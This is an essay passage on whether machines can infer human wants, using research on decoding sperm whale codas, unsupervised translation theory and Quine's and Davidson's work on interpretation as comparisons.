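Some of these assumptions are easy to guess. We assume that people choose worse when they are tired, drunk or tempted, and that someone who regrets an action probably made a mistake. We assume that people mostly mean what they say, and that they want roughly what we want, such as food, company and the respect of their colleagues. We don't assume that a student who fails an exam wanted to fail it. These assumptions make Nadia's behaviour easy to interpret.

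Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out a machine having these assumptions too. Programmers could write some of them down, and a language model can pick up many more from novels, advice columns and arguments between friends, in which people constantly explain one another's mistakes. Children also get some of their assumptions from other people. This is consistent with the theorem because the model has been trained on people's judgements about behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and has learned to interpret people in line with those judgements.

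Deciding whose assumptions the machine should have is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. If a son gives up his career to look after his parents, people in one place may think he is sacrificing what he wants, while people elsewhere think he is doing what he wants most. A machine that had learned only from people who see a sacrifice might try to relieve him of caring for his parents.

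Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want his affection, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it aimed at winning or losing. But we would first have to solve the grounding problem for her brain, as we would for a computer, by working out which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob.

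### Whether a machine has to talk to us

Someone could just ask Alice what she wants. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for "robust value alignment", which means reliably getting a machine to act on human values in complex situations, but doesn't claim that communication is enough.

LaCroix's first argument comes from economics. When one party, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act for them, things can go wrong even if both want the same result. Suppose you think of a number and your friend has to guess it, and you both win a prize if the guess is right. Your friend will probably fail because only you know the number. Conversely, in a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent act in the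 principal's interest. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of missing information. Complex problems need a rich way to pass on information, and language is uniquely good at this because people can combine words to say almost anything as precisely as they like.

The second argument, from LaCroix, is that AI systems need flexible objectives because people's values are complicated and change over time. Modern systems no longer depend on hand-written rules, but developers still fix in advance the objective that training rewards. LaCroix thinks machines will need language to keep up with people's values, since watching people is slow and many different wants could explain the same behavior.

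Both arguments show that language is extremely useful, but it is less clear that they show it is necessary. You could hold up seven fingers to tell your friend the number, and when a patient can't speak, a good nurse learns a lot about what they want from their grimaces and the squeeze of a hand. LaCroix can reply that such signals work only for simple wants, or between people who already have a lot in common. That is plausible, but the evidence better supports LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment.

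The economic argument also treats motives too briefly. A contract controls a selfish agent only if the principal can reward or punish it. Bensinger's genie knows exactly what its owner wants, and the owner might even know what the genie is planning, but a contract won't help if no one is powerful enough to enforce it against the genie.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to language too. Nadia's statement that she wants to lose weight is evidence only if the machine assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. But this assumption is modest, and people make it all the time. The machine can also test it by asking questions. If it asks whether she would like her colleagues to stop bringing cake, she might say that she looks forward to it all week and only wants to avoid buying more on the way home. Observation alone could have taken years to suggest that, and could never have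 ruled out the alternatives.

LaCroix doubts that language models can supply the communication that alignment needs, partly because of Bender and Koller's argument that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. But LaCroix also says that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some of these problems. By that standard, a machine only needs to ask useful questions and act on the answers, so Nadia can tell it to leave the cake alone without first settling whether it means anything by its words.

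## What has been done towards translating whales

As of late 2026, nobody has translated any whale communication into a human language. Nobody can ask a whale what it wants, as they could ask Nadia whether she wants her colleagues to stop bringing cake.

We haven't decoded animal communication yet, though headlines can give a different impression. Even Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, writes only that we are "on the verge of decoding animal communication". Much of the work on whales comes from Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, a nonprofit organisation that studies sperm whales. On its website, *Listen to the whales*, it invites visitors to imagine "a future where we might understand whales". So far its scientists have described the whales' clicks in detail, built a program that imitates them, and worked out a theory of when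 a machine could translate them.

### Rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornaments

Sperm whales live in stable families led by females, and the families belong to larger clans with their own dialects. When they socialise, they exchange codas, which are bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists used to sort codas into types by the number and spacing of the clicks. They counted about 150 types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean, which seemed a small repertoire for animals with such a complicated social life.

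In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) looked again at 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan. Biologists had recorded them from at least 60 whales off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. The researchers found they could describe the codas by combining four features.

Two of these are rhythm and tempo. Suppose one whale makes four clicks with gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and another makes four with gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. The two codas have the same rhythm, because in both the last gap is twice as long as each of the others, but the second has a slower tempo, lasting 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. The recordings contained 18 rhythms and five tempos.

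The third feature is rubato, a gradual lengthening or shortening of codas over an exchange, which the researchers named after the similar practice in music. Consecutive codas from one whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random codas of the same type. When two whales called at once, their codas were closer in length than expected from their type alone, so whales evidently hear these small changes and respond to them.

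The fourth feature is an ornament, an extra click at the end of a coda that otherwise matches its neighbours. About 4% of codas had one. Ornaments were more common at the beginning and end of a whale's run of codas. Another whale was more likely to join in, pause or stop after a coda with an ornament.

If a coda can have any of 18 rhythms and five tempos, with or without an ornament, and can be lengthening, shortening or staying the same length, there are 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 possible combinations. The whales often used at least 143 of them. Sharma and colleagues call this system a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet" and estimate that a coda could carry up to twice as much information as biologists had thought.

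That is the most a coda could carry, and nobody knows how much it actually does. People can say "hello" quickly or slowly, on a rising or falling note, and a listener can hear every difference, but those differences don't make dozens of messages. The recorded codas are also repetitive. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) notes that the two most common types make up about two-thirds of them. Sharma and colleagues say that they studied the structure of the codas and not their meaning.

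Researchers know a little about what codas convey. Some help identify the caller, and a family's dialect shows which clan it belongs to. Sharma and others later trained a model on the timing of clicks, and it could predict the whales' future diving as well as their next codas. That connects the clicks with the whales' behavior, but it doesn't show that the whales are discussing the dive, since a person about to leave a party may talk faster without mentioning leaving.

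### Vowels, and ships

All four features concern the timing of clicks, but the clicks also differ in sound. Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported in 2025 that the mix of frequencies in a coda's clicks varies in regular ways, and they compared the patterns to human vowels, which also differ in which frequencies are strong. Other patterns resemble diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words like "coin". Fishman, in *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, describes the comparison as cautious but controversial. Even if the comparison holds, it concerns how whales build their calls rather than what the calls mean. The vowel in "bat" has no meaning by itself, although changing it makes a different word.

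*Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) still lists what codas encode as something to find out.

*Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports the most recent finding, that several whales in the eastern Caribbean left shorter gaps between clicks when vessels were around, and used one click pattern more than another. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) attributes the research to Project CETI. A translator would need this sort of evidence, because it links a change in the calls to something people can observe. But the change has at least two possible explanations. The whales might be communicating something about the ship, or they might be making themselves heard over its noise.

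### A program that turns finger snaps into codas

In *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) built a program that generates codas. They started with a model that had been trained to fill in missing stretches of sound in 797,000 music tracks. They trained it further on animal recordings and then on about 10,000 codas (roughly six hours of audio). WhAM (short for Whale Acoustics Model) can turn almost any sound into something like a coda. When Fishman snapped her fingers at a laptop, WhAM converted the snaps into whale clicks and predicted which clicks might come next.

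The researchers call this translation, but only "in the acoustic sense". WhAM changes the style of a sound, much as a program might make a piano tune sound like a trumpet. They call translating meaning "a distinct and more ambitious goal".

WhAM's codas are fairly convincing. Five experts on whale sounds could tell them from real ones more often than chance, but in one test they also took 36% of the real codas for fakes. When WhAM was given artificial beeps at random moments, the results were as close to real codas, on an automatic measure of similarity, as one batch of real codas was to another. Random beeps contain no message, so a coda can sound realistic without containing one.

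### The humpback that answered

Whales themselves are better judges of whale calls, and one humpback exchanged calls with people for about 20 minutes. Humpbacks are a different species from sperm whales and make different sounds. In August 2021, Brenda McCowan and her colleagues played a recording of a humpback contact call through an underwater speaker from a boat in southeast Alaska. A female known as Twain came over, circled the boat and called back. The researchers played the call 36 times during the exchange, and when they varied the wait between calls, Twain tended to match it.

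In an analysis McCowan's team published in 2023, observers who hadn't heard the sounds judged from Twain's breathing and surface behaviour that she was at first engaged, then agitated, and finally lost interest and left. The timing of her calls changed along with these stages, and matched the recording most closely at the start.

Twain clearly responded to the call and may have understood it perfectly, but the people on the boat didn't understand it. They knew roughly when humpbacks use it, but not what they had told her by playing it 36 times, or what she answered. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, they had given a suitable symbol without knowing what it meant. They also couldn't have told her anything else, because they had only one call to play.

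### How to translate without a dictionary

Translation programs usually learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. For some languages, they can learn without such pairs. In unsupervised translation, a program is given a lot of English and a lot of French, and tries to match the words so that the patterns in one language fit the patterns in the other. This works partly because English and French speakers write about much the same things.

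In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether a machine could translate a language when it has no sentences paired with their translations and can't assume that the two languages cover the same subjects, since whales don't talk about things like smartphones.

They first had to decide what a correct translation would be, so they imagined a mermaid fluent in both English and sperm whale. The machine succeeds if it gives the translations she would give. Where English has no words for what the whales are discussing, she might write "(something about echolocation)".

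The machine can't consult the mermaid, but it can judge whether an English sentence is a likely thing for her to write. Goldwasser and colleagues call this judgement a prior, and suggest getting it from a language model. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" as more than 1,000 times as probable as the same sentence with "father". The machine then considers every candidate translator and chooses the one whose translations are most plausible overall:

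$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the recorded whale texts, $f_\theta$ is a candidate translator, and $\rho$ is the prior, which measures how plausible each resulting English text is.

A small puzzle shows how this could work. Someone who knows no Welsh has these sentences, and knows only that the Welsh ones are about some of the same facts as the English ones:

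| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

(Mysidacea are small, shrimp-like animals. The rows don't match up.)

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so *bwytaodd* probably means "eat". One Welsh sentence contains *siarc* twice, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* is "shark". The only other animal that appears with *siarc* is *eog*, and the only other one that appears with "sharks" is "salmon", so *eog* is "salmon". The remaining Welsh sentence says that salmon eat *bennog*, which must be "herring". The sentences also show that Welsh puts the verb first.

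This is nearly right. *Bwytaodd* actually means "ate", and nothing in the puzzle could have revealed the tense.

Without the two sentences about sharks eating sharks, the reader knows from the Welsh only that *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. These could be shark, salmon and herring, or just as well salmon, herring and mysidacea. Repeating the two remaining Welsh sentences a million times wouldn't help. The reader needs another fact connecting the animals.

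### What common ground and a richer language are worth

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They treat each language as a network in which the points are things, such as kinds of fish, and the links are facts about them, such as which eats which. They generate the networks at random and prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error rate is at most of the order of

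$$\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^{2}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{\alpha^{2}\, m}}$$

The symbols are:

- $n$, the number of things in the English network, which is 4 in the puzzle.
- $r$, the number of things in the network of the language to be translated, which is 3 in the puzzle and can't be more than $n$.
- $d$, the average number of links per thing, a rough measure of how rich the language is.
- $\alpha$, the common ground, from just above 0 to 1. At 1 the two networks agree on every link between the things they share, as they do in the puzzle. Near 0 they agree hardly more often than chance.
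- $m$, the number of sentences that the machine has to translate.

The error rate is the share of sentences that the machine gets wrong. The first term is the part of the bound that remains however many recordings anyone collects. Suppose English has 65,536 things to talk about, so that $\log n$ (to base 2) is 16. The first term then comes to:

| Common ground (α) | Links per thing (d) | First term |
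|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 640 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 640 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2,560 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2,560 | 0.025 |

Halving the common ground makes this term four times as large, because $\alpha$ is squared. Making the language four times as rich brings it back down. Surprisingly, the theory suggests that a richer language is easier to translate than a simple one, because it gives the machine more clues, just as the sharks that eat sharks did.

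The second term shrinks slowly as recordings accumulate. If the whales have 10,000 things to talk about and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the term is 0.2 with 16 million sentences and 0.1 with 64 million. By comparison, Sharma and colleagues had fewer than 9,000 codas.

These figures are useful only for comparing one case with another, because "of the order of" leaves out a large constant that the full theorem includes. With the constant, the first term is above 1 in every row of the table, so the bound on the error rate is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The actual error could be much lower. When the researchers simulated tiny languages, with up to nine things to match to ten, translators became more accurate as the source language grew. But the theorem is better evidence about what helps translation than about how well anyone will translate whales.

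Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $d$ for sperm whales. The quantity $d$ counts connections between the things the whales communicate about, so the 143 combinations of rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornament aren't an estimate of it. A communication system could have thousands of distinguishable calls and almost no such connections.

### What the theory takes for granted

The theorem assumes that a correct translator exists and is among the candidates. This is reasonable for Welsh, but whether one exists for whales is part of what people want to find out. If codas worked more like laughter or applause than like sentences, the machine would still compare its candidates and output the most plausible English.

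It also assumes that the prior gives every correct translation some probability and favours correct translations over wrong ones. A language model's estimate of what a whale might say comes from human writing, including writing about whales. If whales mostly communicate about things that have never occurred to us, the machine may select translators that make them sound like the whales we imagine.

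Other assumptions are more technical. Different whale texts must have different translations, and someone has to convert the clicks into symbols first. In the network model, a symbol has to stand for the same thing in every sentence, as *siarc* does. The theory also ignores computing time. There are only 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals in the fish puzzle to four English ones, but there are 3,628,800 ways to match nine animals to ten.

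Goldwasser and colleagues have a second model that makes no assumptions about the structure of the source language. It relies on some texts being absurd in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A bad translator will eventually produce such a text, and is more likely to as the whales say more. Suppose a translator always writes "ocean basin" where the whale meant "reef". "I just returned from the ocean basin" is plausible on its own, but the translation goes on to mention many sea turtles at the basin, where turtles don't live. GPT-3 assigned the mistaken version a probability about a thousand times lower than the original.

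That is harder, but not impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Putting the translation out of order

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to test a whale translator using only its English output. The machine translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translation in its original order with a shuffled version and picks the one that makes more sense. If the translations are fabricated, each turn will be unrelated to the next, so the judge will prefer the original order only about half the time. If the judge prefers it much more often than that, the translation probably preserves something from the source.

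In one of their invented conversations, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive soon. She replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale objects that it was fifty. The objection clearly has to come after her reply.

No whale translator exists to test, so the researchers used human languages. They took 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little written material online, and had fifteen language models translate the first six paragraphs of each, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs by comparing each translation with ten shuffled versions. It made each comparison twice, in case it favoured whichever version came first. The articles also existed in English, so a second model scored the translations against the English versions, and the researchers checked whether the two scores agreed. They repeated the experiment with ten languages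 that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human ones.

| Correlation between the two scores | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averaged for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The shuffle test ranked the translators in almost the same order as comparison with the English versions did, at least on Wikipedia. For individual article translations, the correlation was only 0.54, so the two sets of scores shared about 29% of their variation. Some of the disagreement arises because the English articles often aren't direct translations. Still, a researcher with one translated whale conversation would be relying on the weaker correlation for individual translations.

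For the invented languages, the translators also received a full description of the language and its speakers' imaginary culture, which no whale translator would have. The experiment shows that the test can pick out the better of several translators that partly work, but nobody has shown that it could pick out the first working translator from many that fail.

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai describe several ways the test can go wrong. A perfect translator can fail if cows only ever call "I'm here. Where are you?" and "I'm hungry", because no order of those calls makes more sense than another, so the translator scores 0.5. If every turn began with a number, a bad translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. The researchers point out that anyone who read the output would notice.

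Whale codas may contain a subtler version of those numbers. Because of rubato, the length of a coda tends to drift gradually over an exchange. If a machine turned each length into a remark about the temperature, the remarks would describe a sea that slowly got warmer. A reader would find nothing odd in the translation, and it would make more sense in its original order than shuffled, because it would preserve a real pattern in the clicks even though the meaning was invented.

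The shuffle test also needs conversations in which order matters. *Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) reports some sign of this in 1,952 codas. The sound of the next coda was easier to predict from the last two codas than from the last one alone. This is encouraging for the test, although music has the same property.

### Asking the animal

A rival standard requires the animal to respond. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), an essay by Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University, takes its name from the fictional doctor who learned to talk to animals. As ScienceAlert reports, a machine has to do three things to pass:

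1. It must use the animal's own signals, and not teach it new ones.
2. It must use them in several situations, and not only in courtship, for example, or when there is danger.
3. It must get a measurable response, as if the animal were communicating with one of its own kind.

A robot bee has met the first and third conditions. Honeybees tell each other where food is by a "waggle dance", and real bees that watched the robot's dance flew to the place it indicated. But the robot can't communicate with them about anything else. The exchange with Twain falls short in the same way. The researchers played a real humpback call and she answered it, but it was the only call they had.

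Yovel and Rechavi think the second condition may be very hard to meet for any animal. Much of animal communication concerns a few matters, such as alarm and courtship, so animals may have no signals for most of what people would like to ask. Yovel and Rechavi also warn that a program looking for patterns will find some that mean nothing to the animal, so they want controlled experiments. If researchers think a call means danger, they can play it and see whether the animals flee.

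Yovel's work on bats shows how much translation depends on watching the animals. In Advanced Science News' *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (2023), he explains that his group can tell from bats' calls whether they are fighting over food, sex or a place to sleep. Biologists can see bats having these fights, but they see very little of what sperm whales do a kilometre down.

In 2024 Sharma and colleagues agreed with Yovel and Rechavi that experiments are needed, writing that working out what codas mean will require playing sounds to wild whales. A year later Paradise, Gruber and Kalai argued that, for a sufficiently complex language, researchers may be able to test a translator without such experiments. Gruber, who founded Project CETI, is an author of both papers.

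One reason to avoid playback is that it can harm the animals. Male sperm whales have broken off dives after hearing recordings of killer whales, and Fishman reports that whales have also fallen silent, swum away and even charged research boats. Another reason is cost. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai calculate that if recording one more conversation costs 1/2,400 as much as one experiment, a team relying on recordings could spend a quarter as much and end up with a translator that scored at most about 0.05 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. But this score measures how well the translations fit whatever the team has observed, or how much sense they make in sequence. If a wrong translation can do well on that score, as the one about the warming sea might, then more recordings of the same kind won't expose it, but playing the supposed word for "warm" to a whale might.

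The best recent example of asking an animal is an experiment with zebra finches by Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley. Elie won the 2026 prize in a competition based on the Doctor Dolittle challenge, and Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026) describes the experiment. Her team had sorted the finches' calls into 11 kinds, such as calls for hunger or aggression, and wanted to know whether the birds sorted them in the same way. The finches learned to press buttons that played calls, and each day only one kind of call earned them seeds. The birds evidently grouped calls by what they are for, because they confused the calls they use to keep in touch over long and short distances, which sound very different, but didn't confuse the short-distance call with a short alarm call that sounds like it.

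This goes well beyond anything researchers have established for codas, but it still isn't conversation. Jeremy Coller, who funds the prize, says that two-way communication "remains tantalizingly out of reach", though he is convinced that someone will "crack the code by 2030". Elie's method requires animals that will press buttons for seeds in a laboratory, and nobody has suggested how to run a similar experiment with sperm whales.

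## What the whale comparison shows about machines and human wants

Nobody has built a whale translator, but people already disagree about what one would prove. Some think it would show that understanding isn't limited to persons. Others think it wouldn't, because a machine could translate whales without understanding anything. Working out what humans want may also be as hard for a machine as understanding whales is for us, because the machine doesn't share our lives.

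### Doing what no person can

The argument in favour of machines goes like this:

1. Translating what whales communicate takes understanding.
2. A machine could translate it, although no person can.

So something that isn't a person could understand, and understanding isn't intrinsic to persons.

Gašper Beguš, the linguist who reported vowel-like patterns in codas, has also studied how machines handle human language. In a talk that OpenAI summarises, he described language models as capable of recursion (putting phrases inside other phrases) and of analysing language itself, which challenges the old belief that only humans can learn a complex language. Machines have already done these things, but they haven't done what the whale argument relies on. The closest existing systems sort animal calls. According to Nautilus, a model called NatureLM-audio can identify a sound as coming from crows,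 along with the number of crows, their age and the type of call, but not what they were communicating.

An argument can start from an imagined case, as Searle's does, but imagining a machine that translates whale communication does not support the disputed premise that translation requires understanding. Searle could agree that such a machine might exist one day and still deny that it would need to understand anything.

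If the machine existed and worked, people could read its translations and know what the whales were communicating too. They just couldn't find out unaided. Nobody can see Neptune without a telescope either, and we don't conclude that telescopes understand astronomy. A defender of the argument can answer that a telescope only gathers light, while a translator has to work out which English sentence fits a coda. That is a fair answer, but it means that whether the machine understands depends on how it works out the sentence, not on whether a person could have done the same.

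Whale behavior also suggests that understanding isn't confined to humans. If a calf calls and its mother comes, she has presumably understood what it wants. Haugeland could easily accept this, because whales have bodies, families and something to lose. The example therefore doesn't support the claim that a machine with none of these can understand.

### The linguist and the rabbit

To say that a whale translator had succeeded, we would need to know what makes a translation right. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that, strictly speaking, nothing makes one translation the right one. He argued this by imagining "radical translation", in which a linguist has to translate an unknown language with no dictionary and no interpreter.

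A rabbit runs past a linguist and a man whose language she is trying to learn. He says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains how she can test the guess once she has worked out his words for "yes" and "no". She points to a rabbit of a different colour and asks, "Gavagai?", and he says yes. She asks again when an owl is there, and he says no. After enough such tests, she can be fairly sure that he will agree to "Gavagai" whenever she would agree to "rabbit".

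But wherever there is a whole rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the rabbit's life. If "gavagai" applied to the parts or the stages, the man would say yes and no on exactly the same occasions. Pointing more carefully won't help. *Word Learning under Infinite Uncertainty* (2014) quotes Quine's remark, "Point to a rabbit and you have pointed to a stage of a rabbit". Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was correct, not just that the linguist couldn't discover it. He also thought that whole sentences have rival translations.

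In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit", and Quine didn't deny that people translate successfully. In a passage in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, he says she takes for granted that the man is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. That is sensible to assume about another human, but much riskier with an animal that navigates by echoes. Researchers also can't ask a sperm whale the linguist's questions, because nobody knows how it would say yes or no, or whether it ever does.

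Much of Quine's puzzle doesn't matter to someone who only wants to help. If the man is hungry and asks for gavagai, anyone who hands him a rabbit also hands him all its parts. The mistakes that matter are more ordinary. Sacramento State's notes list "Hand me my bow and arrows" and "I sure am hungry" among the things he might have meant, and these call for different responses. Further observation does help here, since a man already holding his bow probably isn't asking for it.

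Nadia's cake was a harder case because the rival explanations fitted everything she did but implied opposite kinds of help.

### Matching two unknown languages

The argument that a translation wouldn't show understanding also has two premises:

1. A machine could learn which English sentence goes with which coda just by comparing patterns.
2. Comparing patterns takes no grasp of what either the codas or the sentences are about.

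So the fact that a machine translated whales wouldn't show that it understood them.

The Welsh puzzle about fish supports this. The solver matched *siarc* with "sharks" because each was the only animal that appeared twice in one sentence. If the English sentences were replaced with equally simple ones in a language she doesn't know, the same reasoning would still work. She would end up with a short, correct dictionary from Welsh into the other language without knowing that any of it is about fish.

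In the terms of Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, she can translate, because she can pair sentences in one language with sentences in another, but she can't interpret. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, an interpreter uses her own sentences to connect the speaker's sentences with the world. For example, an interpreter knows that a German speaker's "Es regnet" is true if it is raining where the speaker is.

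The whale researchers Petri and Gruber make a similar distinction in *Alien Translations*, a speculative piece presented as a record from 2044, where they write that "translation is not understanding". They say that even whale biologists can't tell Project CETI's synthetic codas from real ones, a stronger claim than the results with WhAM support, but that nobody knows what the sounds mean.

The theory of unsupervised translation uses a language model to judge that a calf is more likely to nurse from its mother than from its father. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the finished translator doesn't have to make such judgments, only turn codas into sentences. Translation programs are usually much smaller than language models for that reason. They mention one of the best, which had 5 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. This strengthens the argument, because even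 if the language model understood something about calves, the translator it helped to choose might not.

This shows that translation isn't proof of understanding, but it doesn't show that a machine that translated whale calls would understand nothing. A student could pass an exam by copying, but that doesn't mean every student who passes has copied. To show that the machine understands nothing, someone has to say what it would be missing and then check whether that is missing.

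If the machine lacks the connection between sentences and circumstances, engineers could try to supply it. They could give the machine underwater microphones, tags on the whales and the positions of ships, then test whether it used its translations to predict what the whales did next. The solver of the puzzle can't do anything like that with her dictionary. If the machine lacks a life in which something matters, no microphone will provide it. And if symbols can never mean anything to a computer, as Searle held, then replacing Chinese with whale communication adds nothing to his argument.

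### Whether a machine is in our position with whales

The argument from our lack of a shared life can be put like this:

1. To interpret another creature, you have to assume that it is a good deal like you, and only a shared life makes that assumption safe.
2. A machine shares no more of our lives than we share of a whale's.

So a machine can't reliably work out what we want.

Davidson gives some support to the first premise. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe, and an interpreter who starts from nothing knows neither. Suppose someone keeps calling emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may use it as we do and have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons consistently and mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in her place.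 Interpretation requires this assumption, because if the interpreter could find no consistency in what someone said and did, there would be nothing to interpret.

An airport attendant who sees a traveller hurrying towards Terminal B assumes, without thinking, that she wants to catch her flight and has got one fact wrong, because that is what would make him hurry there himself. A machine has no experience of being late, so it is not obvious what it would believe or want in her place.

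Wittgenstein's remark that "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it" seems to point the same way. People often take this to mean that we couldn't understand a lion because we don't share its form of life, but readers have disagreed about it for decades, as Schroeder (2018) explains in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*. Some have treated it as a claim about lions, and the zoologist Marc Bekoff objected that we understand cats' communication quite well. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought Wittgenstein meant that lions live too differently from us for any noise they made to count as speech. On their view, the talking lions of fairy tales are just people who look like lions. Hanjo Glock took the remark to mean that if lions had a language of growls and roars, we could never learn it.

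Schroeder thinks all of them have missed the point. Wittgenstein wrote that we couldn't understand the lion, not that we couldn't understand its language, and he held elsewhere that we wouldn't call noises a language if we couldn't learn to understand them. According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that we understand others by seeing what goes on inside them. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill all the male cubs. Someone baffled by this would be no less baffled if the lion announced that it was about to kill its predecessor's cubs. Wittgenstein says in the same passage that a visitor to a country with very strange traditions can master the language and still not understand the people. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, also reads Wittgenstein as distinguishing between understanding a person and understanding the meaning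 of their words.

Glock's reading would count against machines only if they couldn't learn our languages, and they use them very well. Schroeder's is more worrying, because a machine might follow every word the traveller says without seeing why she would rather miss a meeting than her sister's wedding.

Current language models do generally recognize that sort of thing, because they have much more to learn from than we have with whales. We have some thousands of codas, and no whale has ever explained one to us. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people say what they wanted, why they were hurt and what they had really meant. It also doesn't have to translate our language into an earlier one of its own. Davidson's interpreter has to imagine herself in the speaker's place, but a model can draw on what many people in that position have written.

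People can also correct a machine when it misunderstands them. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) compares image-recognition systems to Quine's linguist. If every picture of a wolf that a system learns from has snow in it, the system may take "wolf" to mean snow, and more pictures of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Someone who notices can show it wolves on grass and snow without wolves. If a chatbot directs the traveller to the shops in Terminal B, she can correct it in one sentence by saying that she meant the gates. We haven't recognised any attempt by whales to correct our misunderstandings of them.

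These differences don't remove the problem entirely. *Concept Alignment* (2024) asks whether an AI's use of English should convince us that it means the same by its words as we do. The system with the wolves could give right answers for a long time before anyone discovered it was relying on the snow. Correction works only when somebody notices a mistake, and people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. These are reasons to expect particular errors and look for them, but they don't put a machine in the position we are in with whales.

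Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask how people could interpret a machine whose concepts were unlike ours. They warn that the methods of Quine and Davidson might not work on a system with no beliefs or desires. But they also describe AI systems as a mixture of the alien and the familiar. People build these systems to serve human purposes, and we can use those purposes to start interpreting them. We can't do the same with whales, because nobody built them for a purpose.

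### What a calf wants and what a sentence is for

Translating whales is different from knowing what they want, a distinction missing from the arguments so far. A calf might stay at the surface and call while its mother dives, then swim to her side as soon as she comes up. We can tell that it wants its mother without translating the call.

Pet owners can often tell what their animals want without words. Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, describes buttons that play recorded words, which some dogs learn to press when they want food, water or a cuddle. The buttons replace gestures and noises that the owners could mostly understand already, such as a dog carrying its lead to the door when it wants a walk.

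A translation can also be correct and still miss what the speaker wants. Suppose a visitor to a café in Cardiff says it's cold because she wants the door closed. Her phone translates the remark into perfect Welsh, but the owner just agrees and leaves the door open. Similarly, a machine might correctly translate a coda as "The calf is at the surface", and we still wouldn't know whether the whale was giving a warning, asking another whale to stay with the calf or answering a question. Goldwasser and colleagues count a translation as successful if it matches what their imaginary mermaid would write, but they acknowledge that this "does not guarantee functional utility".

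A device can satisfy a want without understanding it. An article in The Conversation gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, which can switch to a higher power when someone presses a button, though it doesn't understand why they need it. This is enough to clean a carpet because the person has already turned the want into a complete instruction.

Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* warns that phrases such as "I'm hungry" may make us feel that we understand animals, although the words are ours. When a translation expresses a want, we can at least check it against the animal's behavior. Two parties might talk through a faulty translator for years without noticing the errors, but if the translator reported that a whale was hungry and the whale kept ignoring squid, someone would begin to doubt the translation.

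### Ants with human servants

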